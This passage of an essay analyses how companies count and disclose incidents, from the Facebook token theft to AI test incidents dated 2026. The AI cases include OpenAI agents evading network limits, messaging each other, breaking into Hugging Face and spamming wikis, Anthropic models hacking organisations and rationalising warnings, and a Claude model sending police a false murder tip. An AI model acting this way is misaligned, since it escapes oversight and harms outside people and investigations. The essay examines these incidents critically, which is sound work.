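| Meta, Muse chat sharing, October 2026 | 6,800 conversations, counted by outsiders | None | Partly | Outside researchers | About 12 days after their report | No |
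| OpenAI, agents on outside systems, 2026 | 1 organisation, later more than 100 | None | Partly | OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside researchers | 2 days after an alert, 8 weeks after the first signs | Yes, upwards |
| Anthropic, report of 30 July 2026 | 3 incidents | 6 of 141,006 test runs | Yes | Anthropic | 6 days | Yes, up to 4 |
| Anthropic, report of 9 September 2026 | 4 incidents | From about 481 million transcripts | Yes | Anthropic | 1 to 6 weeks | No |
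| Anthropic, report of 9 October 2026 | None | None | No | Anthropic | 11 days after finding the best-known case | No number |

Ten well-known cases can't show how companies usually behave, because they leave out incidents that companies kept quiet about or never found. In half of these cases, users, customers or outside researchers noticed the problem before the company did.

### What makes a number easy to get

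In September 2018 Facebook investigated a spike in the use of "View As", a feature that let people see how their profile looked to others. Attackers had used a flaw in it to steal access tokens, the digital keys that keep someone logged in. Three days after recognising the attack, Facebook announced that it affected almost 50 million accounts, switched the feature off and reset the tokens. Two weeks later it lowered the figure to about 30 million and said the attackers had taken contact details from 15 million people, contact details and more from 14 million, and nothing from 1 million.

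A crashed computer, like a stolen token, leaves a trace that a program can count without anyone reading a message. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows machines, and withdrew it 78 minutes later. The next day Microsoft estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million devices, or less than 1% of all Windows machines. Microsoft could count them better than CrowdStrike partly because many Windows computers send it a report when they crash. It later said that only some of the 8.5 million devices had sent these reports, but it did not explain how it had estimated the rest.

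The CrowdStrike figure is a good count of devices, but it doesn't measure harm well. The owner of a crashed laptop might lose a morning, while crashed machines at an airline can strand thousands of people. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights. The share makes the damage look even smaller, because its denominator includes hundreds of millions of home computers that never ran CrowdStrike's software.

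In March 2023, a bug in the software that ChatGPT used to store data temporarily showed some users the titles of other people's chats. OpenAI took the service offline on 20 March. Four days later, it said the bug might also have exposed the payment details of 1.2% of the subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, its paid plan, who were active during a nine-hour window. It did not say how many people that was. The details included names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers.

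OpenAI didn't say how many subscribers were active in those nine hours. The bug exposed 1.2% of them, which would be 1,200 people if 100,000 were active and 12,000 if a million were. Applying that percentage to all subscribers would give too high a number, because many had not used the service that night. OpenAI wrote to the people affected, so it must have had a list of them and could have published the total. It gave neither a count nor a percentage for the chat titles.

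### Less than 1% of requests, about 30% of users

The most informative AI disclosure about an ordinary fault is Anthropic's September 2025 report on three bugs that made some of Claude's answers worse for several weeks. One bug, which began on 5 August, sent some requests to servers set up for a different kind of request. At first it affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers then increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

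Anthropic also reported that about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, its programming tool, in that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The three figures are compatible. If each request has a 0.8% chance of going astray, someone who sends 45 requests has a 30% chance of at least one bad answer:

1 − 0.992^45 = 30%

Once a conversation had reached the wrong server, its later messages were likely to go there too, so some users got a long run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. Publishing only the 0.8% figure would have left the affected users wondering why their experience was so much worse than the figure suggested.

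In the report, Anthropic explained why the investigation had taken so long. Its privacy controls limit when engineers can look at users' conversations, especially those that users have not sent in as feedback. These limits kept engineers from examining the faulty answers they needed to reproduce the bugs. Anthropic said its own quality tests had also failed to pick up what users were complaining about.

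The privacy explanation is convincing for the diagnosis, since engineers had to read bad answers to work out what was wrong. It is much less convincing for the count, because once engineers knew that the fault lay in the routing, they could presumably count the misrouted requests from server records, which contain no conversation. Counting is harder for a developer that withdraws a capability because of what the model wrote or drew, since a person or an automated system has to examine the content to tell which uses were harmful.

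### Withdrawn without a number

Meta's withdrawal of an Instagram feature in July 2026 shows that a company may publish nothing even when counting would be easy. The feature let people generate images of someone by typing the name of their public account, and it was on unless the account's owner disabled it in the settings. Meta announced the feature on a Tuesday and removed it that Friday, after the performers' union SAG-AFTRA had urged members to opt out, according to Fox Business' *Meta shuts down AI tool after backlash over public Instagram accounts*.

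Meta said in a statement that "this feature missed the mark, so it's no longer available". The statement did not include how many images people had made, how many accounts they had used or how many of the images were abusive. When Fox Business asked for comment, Meta referred it to the same statement.

Outsiders can't count the people in Grok's pictures without matching faces across millions of images. Users of Meta's feature had to type an account's name, so Meta could have counted the distinct names in three days of requests to find how many accounts had owners who appeared in images, or at least had content that users asked for. Some accounts belong to bands or shops, and some requests will have failed, but the result would still have been closer to a count of victims than anything published about Grok. Meta could then have estimated how many of the images did harm by checking a sample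 of the requests.

Without figures, readers have to rely on anecdotes. Fox Business interviewed Neal Shah, who runs a care company and whose likeness fraudsters had used in fake advertisements for supplements. The interview shows how much damage a faked likeness can do, but it doesn't connect those advertisements to the Instagram feature, so it can't show whether the feature caused any fraud in the three days it was available.

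In October Meta suspended another feature, which let people share their chats with its AI agent Muse. Anyone with the link could open a shared chat without signing in. Washenko (2026) reported in *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed* that researchers had accessed 6,800 shared conversations, some containing internal company documents. The security firm Claroc had reported the problem to Meta on 8 October, according to AiSeek's *Meta pauses Muse chat sharing; all 40 pages checked return errors* (2026). Washenko's story about the suspension appeared on 20 October.

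The 6,800 conversations are a minimum. The web addresses of shared chats remain in passive DNS databases, which record the domain names that people's computers look up. The researchers probably found the chats through such a database, in which case they found only those whose addresses it had recorded. Meta knows how many chats its users shared, but the total exposure is still not public.

After the suspension, Claroc rechecked 40 of the 6,800 pages, and all of them returned errors. If it chose the 40 at random, up to 7% of the pages, or about 490, could still have been open at 95% confidence. That estimate is probably too high, because Meta switched off the whole feature at once, which likely disabled all the pages together.

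A developer may also withdraw a model because of harm it might cause. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after an order from the US government. It is unclear whether anyone then estimated how often customers had already misused them. The content needed for such an estimate should have existed for most customers, because Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for both models had taken effect on 9 June. Even an estimate close to zero would have been useful, because it would have shown that the suspension interrupted little real misuse.

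### Some totals fall and others rise

Facebook's total fell by 40% in two weeks, while those of OpenAI and Anthropic rose. The direction depended on what each company counted first.

Facebook first counted every account whose token the attackers might have stolen. It had to reset those tokens anyway, and resetting too many was safer than resetting too few. That count could only fall once the investigation showed which tokens the attackers had taken. OpenAI and Anthropic first counted only the cases they had confirmed, so any others they found later would raise the total.

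Readers can therefore guess from the wording whether a company's first figure will rise or fall. "Up to" and "may have affected" usually introduce a maximum, and "we have identified" introduces a minimum. A company that published both at the start would give readers a range without any statistics. Facebook, for example, could have given the number of stolen tokens it had confirmed so far as the minimum and 50 million as the maximum.

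People may also judge downward and upward revisions unfairly. Facebook's second announcement sounded like good news even though 30 million people had lost control of their accounts. Anthropic's fourth incident sounded like an admission, although the company had searched far more records than it had to. Companies might learn from this to start with a high figure, which would probably do no harm, but they might also learn to stop searching for more incidents.

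### Two days or eight weeks

It is hard to say how long OpenAI took to disclose that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, because it is hard to say when OpenAI knew. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) sets out the dates:

- In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and using the internet when they should not have been able to.
- On 5 July, after an outage caused by the agents, the security team opened an incident, closed some of the gaps and let the tests resume. The leaders in charge did not know the significance of what the other team had seen.
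- From 10 July agents got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July.
- On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to investigate. It connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and on 21 July it notified the company and the public.

OpenAI took two days to respond after the alert, but about eight weeks after the first sighting. The difference could matter legally because, as The Next Web pointed out, reporting duties begin only when a company knows about an incident. But in May the agents had not yet broken into anyone else's systems, so a report then could only have warned of the risk. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded faster to some of the early signals.

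According to the August report, the agents were taking a hacking test with 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task. A search of old transcripts for similar behaviour should probably start with tasks that no model could solve.

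OpenAI also reported that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the company had used its investigation's findings to improve how well its monitors catch the kinds of behaviour in this incident. If the current system includes those improvements, it had the same advantage that Anthropic's wide scan had when it found four incidents its designers already knew about.

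### OpenAI's growing list

Three days after the first disclosure, OpenAI was still giving few details. It told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a technical report after completing its review, but gave no date. OpenAI later disclosed that another service was affected, an application that a customer ran on the cloud platform Modal, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape*.

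Outsiders then found a case that OpenAI had known about but not disclosed. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents had made about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years, so almost none of the posts could be ordinary traffic. The researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. On 5 September, OpenAI acknowledged the omission, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

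OpenAI did not at first explain what it had known or why it had waited, according to CTech. In a statement quoted by Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company defended not reporting every case by saying that it had already published early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways and considered the wiki an instance of the same behaviour.

Describing a general tendency with one example is a reasonable way to tell other researchers about a new risk, but the owner of the wiki can't recognise their own site from that description. Nobody can estimate the total number of cases from it either, because one example could represent three cases or 3,000.

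Reports of more sites followed within days. Reuters reported ten, based on the work of six independent investigators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. The agents had mostly used them as message boards, which was closer to spam than to hacking. Fortune (2026) reported twelve, including a Vanderbilt University page whose public statistics showed agents requesting a single news address tens of thousands of times. The two lists probably overlap, so adding them would count some sites twice. The Next Web noted that in the same week OpenAI asked Congress to require companies to give prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls.

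By the end of September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations, whereas the known total about ten weeks earlier was one. This rise is not evidence of a hundredfold increase in misbehaviour by the agents, because OpenAI was still searching older records and had begun to include parties that its models had affected in what it called "less significant ways". OpenAI has never published the share of agent runs involved, which would require it to disclose how many runs it had searched.

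### Anthropic's three reports

Anthropic's first report, on 30 July, is the most complete disclosure in the table. It gave a count, a denominator, a description of the search and a timeline. Staff stopped all cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day the review began, and on 27 July they notified the affected organisations and the partner that had built the tests.

The headline figure in a disclosure depends on what the company counts. Anthropic counted three incidents because its models had got into the systems of three organisations. In one incident, the model published a harmful software package that was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic reported that in another, the model scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into one of them. One could therefore describe the same events as affecting three organisations, more than 15 computers or thousands of scanned targets.

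OpenAI's total of more than 100 counts organisations that its agents might have affected, many of them only slightly. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to apply the same definition to the same kinds of record before anyone could conclude from their totals that OpenAI's models misbehaved 30 times as often as Anthropic's.

The second report, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), added the January incident that the first scan had missed. It left out a case that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had already reported on 4 August. In a test run by the Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The Institute had deliberately given the model internet access, whereas Anthropic's four incidents all came from connections left open by mistake. Anthropic said it had excluded the case and planned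 to assess it later. Including it brings the number of known incidents involving Claude in cybersecurity tests to five.

Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to act as its developers intend), because the models had been told they were in a simulation. The September report identified two faults in the models themselves, according to The Next Web. The models had read the evidence selectively in ways that justified what they were doing, and they had kept working on the task even when that could cause harm. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reported that Mythos 5's recklessness worried the company most.

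This revision may affect an estimate of harm more than the fourth incident does. If an open connection was the main cause, similar incidents should occur only in tests where somebody left a connection open by mistake, so a search can concentrate on those tests. But if the models tend to explain away warning signs, similar behaviour could occur wherever an agent can reach something valuable.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

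The third report, on 9 October, described four kinds of unintended action but did not give the number of cases of each. It covered the false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder. The police called the two-month delay in finding and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

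The delay was closer to three months. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to notify the police. Nine days is a long time to leave a police force with invented evidence, but even if Anthropic had called as soon as it found the tip, the delay would have been ten weeks. To shorten it much further, the company would have had to check its test logs sooner.

The tip appears to have done little damage, because the police department's system marked it as spam and it never reached the detectives. Anthropic had no control over that filter, so the outcome was luck. A developer that judges severity only by outcome would rank this incident low, but might rank an identical tip as a serious obstruction of a murder inquiry if it went to a city with a weaker filter.

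Anthropic could have reported how often Claude submitted forms it should not have, because the web pages it visited were randomly selected. Claude was inventing and performing example tasks on those pages, and its instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. As a hypothetical example, if Claude had visited 50,000 pages and wrongly submitted a form on 20 of them, the rate would be 0.04%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02% to 0.06%. Anthropic's logs should contain the actual figures. The rate would apply only to this task, in which nobody had asked Claude to submit the forms, and would be a poor guide to ordinary use.

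*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after these findings. This should have closed the exposure window for the tests, but not for Claude's other work inside the company, where some of the actions also occurred.

### "No evidence of misuse"

Companies often end a disclosure by saying they have found no evidence of misuse. Readers may learn almost nothing from this statement, even if it is true. Until Anthropic found the false tip in its logs, both it and the police could honestly have said they had no evidence of Claude sending false information to the police.

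How reassuring the phrase should be depends on the chance that the records would have revealed misuse if there had been any. Call that chance *d*, and suppose that before anyone looks there is a 20% probability that somebody misused a bug. If a search then finds nothing, the probability of misuse falls to

0.2 × (1 − *d*) / (1 − 0.2 × *d*)

With *d* at 90%, the probability of misuse drops from 20% to 2.4%. With *d* at 50%, it drops to 11%. The first Google+ bug existed for about three years, but Google had only two weeks of logs. A single misuse at a random moment in those years had at most a 1.3% chance of falling within the logs. Finding none would therefore lower the probability of misuse only from 20% to 19.8%.

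An outside app that collected data every week would have had a much better chance of appearing in those two weeks, but its requests might have looked just like those from an honest developer's app. A log of requests shows that an app received someone's email address and occupation, but not whether the developer later sold them.

Complete records don't solve that problem. When Google announced the second Google+ bug, which lasted six days, it said it had no evidence that app developers knew about their access or had misused it, according to ITPro's *Second Google+ API bug exposes private data of 52.5 million*. Its count of affected users was much more reliable than before, but its claim about misuse was no better supported, because anything developers did with the data would have happened on their own computers. A longer log makes the count of exposed people more reliable, but *d* for misuse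 may still be close to zero.

Facebook made a stronger statement of this kind after attackers stole login tokens in 2018. The tokens could also have given the attackers access to other companies' apps that people log in to with their Facebook account. A few days after announcing the attack, Facebook said it had analysed its logs for all the outside apps that people had installed or logged in to during the attack, and had so far found no evidence that the attackers had used any of them. This statement was stronger because it specified the harm, the records and the period, and because a login of this kind normally leaves an entry in those records. Cloudflare was similarly precise after Cloudbleed, when it admitted that its records for the earlier months were much noisier.

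The claim about Muse is weaker. AiSeek reports that Claroc saw no evidence that anyone had maliciously exploited the shared chats, but Claroc is an outside firm and presumably had no access to Meta's server logs. It could have noticed misuse only if stolen documents had turned up in public. Meta's logs might show one address opening thousands of chats, but some of that traffic would come from the researchers, and a thief who read only ten chats about one company would look like any other visitor.

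For an AI capability, *d* also depends on whether the developer knew what to look for. Harmful pictures, bad advice and flattery appear in the service's own outputs, so the developer can search for them if it still has the content and a definition of the harm. It has few records of what people did with those outputs. "We found no evidence of misuse" may therefore mean that reviewers read a large sample and found nothing, that a classifier trained for something else flagged nothing, or that nobody looked.

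Readers can also easily misread the scope of such a statement. In August OpenAI wrote that the Hugging Face events "did not affect OpenAI customer data". In September it emerged that its agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online. The images apparently leaked in other episodes, which would not contradict the August statement. But a customer who had read that statement as covering OpenAI's agents in general would have been wrong.

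A company could replace the phrase with a sentence or two about the search, so that readers can judge how much to rely on the empty result. For example, a developer might write that it searched all the requests from 1 to 30 June, that the search found 45 of 50 planted cases, that no content survives from before June, and that its records can't show what users did with the images afterwards.

### Why companies hold back detail

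Companies most often say they withhold details to protect the organisations that were harmed. In July Anthropic promised to publish one lightly redacted transcript, but said it could not yet release the others without putting the affected organisations at risk. It was arranging for the evaluator METR to see all the transcripts. In October Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It had notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House.

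This is a good reason to withhold names and technical details while a weakness remains open, but a poor one to withhold totals. Anthropic could have said how many agencies and forms were involved without helping an attacker find any of them, as it did with the number of incidents and runs in July.

A second reason for not publishing, which OpenAI gave in July, is that the investigation is unfinished. Early details can be wrong, as Anthropic's explanation of its models' behaviour partly was, but a company could use this reason to publish nothing for as long as it keeps investigating. Facebook published its figure of 50 million within three days and corrected it later, and few people now hold the first figure against it. Facebook did not say at any point who might be behind the attack, because the FBI had asked it not to. Such a request limits what a company can say about how an incident happened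 much more than what it can say about the incident's size.

OpenAI's third reason was that there was no agreed standard for reporting misaligned behaviour, particularly when it doesn't look like a traditional security incident. It said that its own disclosure practices "need to expand", and it published a framework eleven days later. There was indeed no agreed standard, which explains why two companies would report the same event differently, but it hardly explains why one of them would leave out 17,000 posts on somebody else's website.

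Companies seldom mention that detailed disclosures bring them worse publicity. As long as publishing figures is voluntary, a company that counts carefully will tend to look worse than one that doesn't count at all. The Next Web called Anthropic's September report unusually specific for a corporate disclosure, but its headline was about 481 million transcripts and models that had reached the open internet. Meta's three sentences about the Instagram feature gave reporters no figure to put in a headline.
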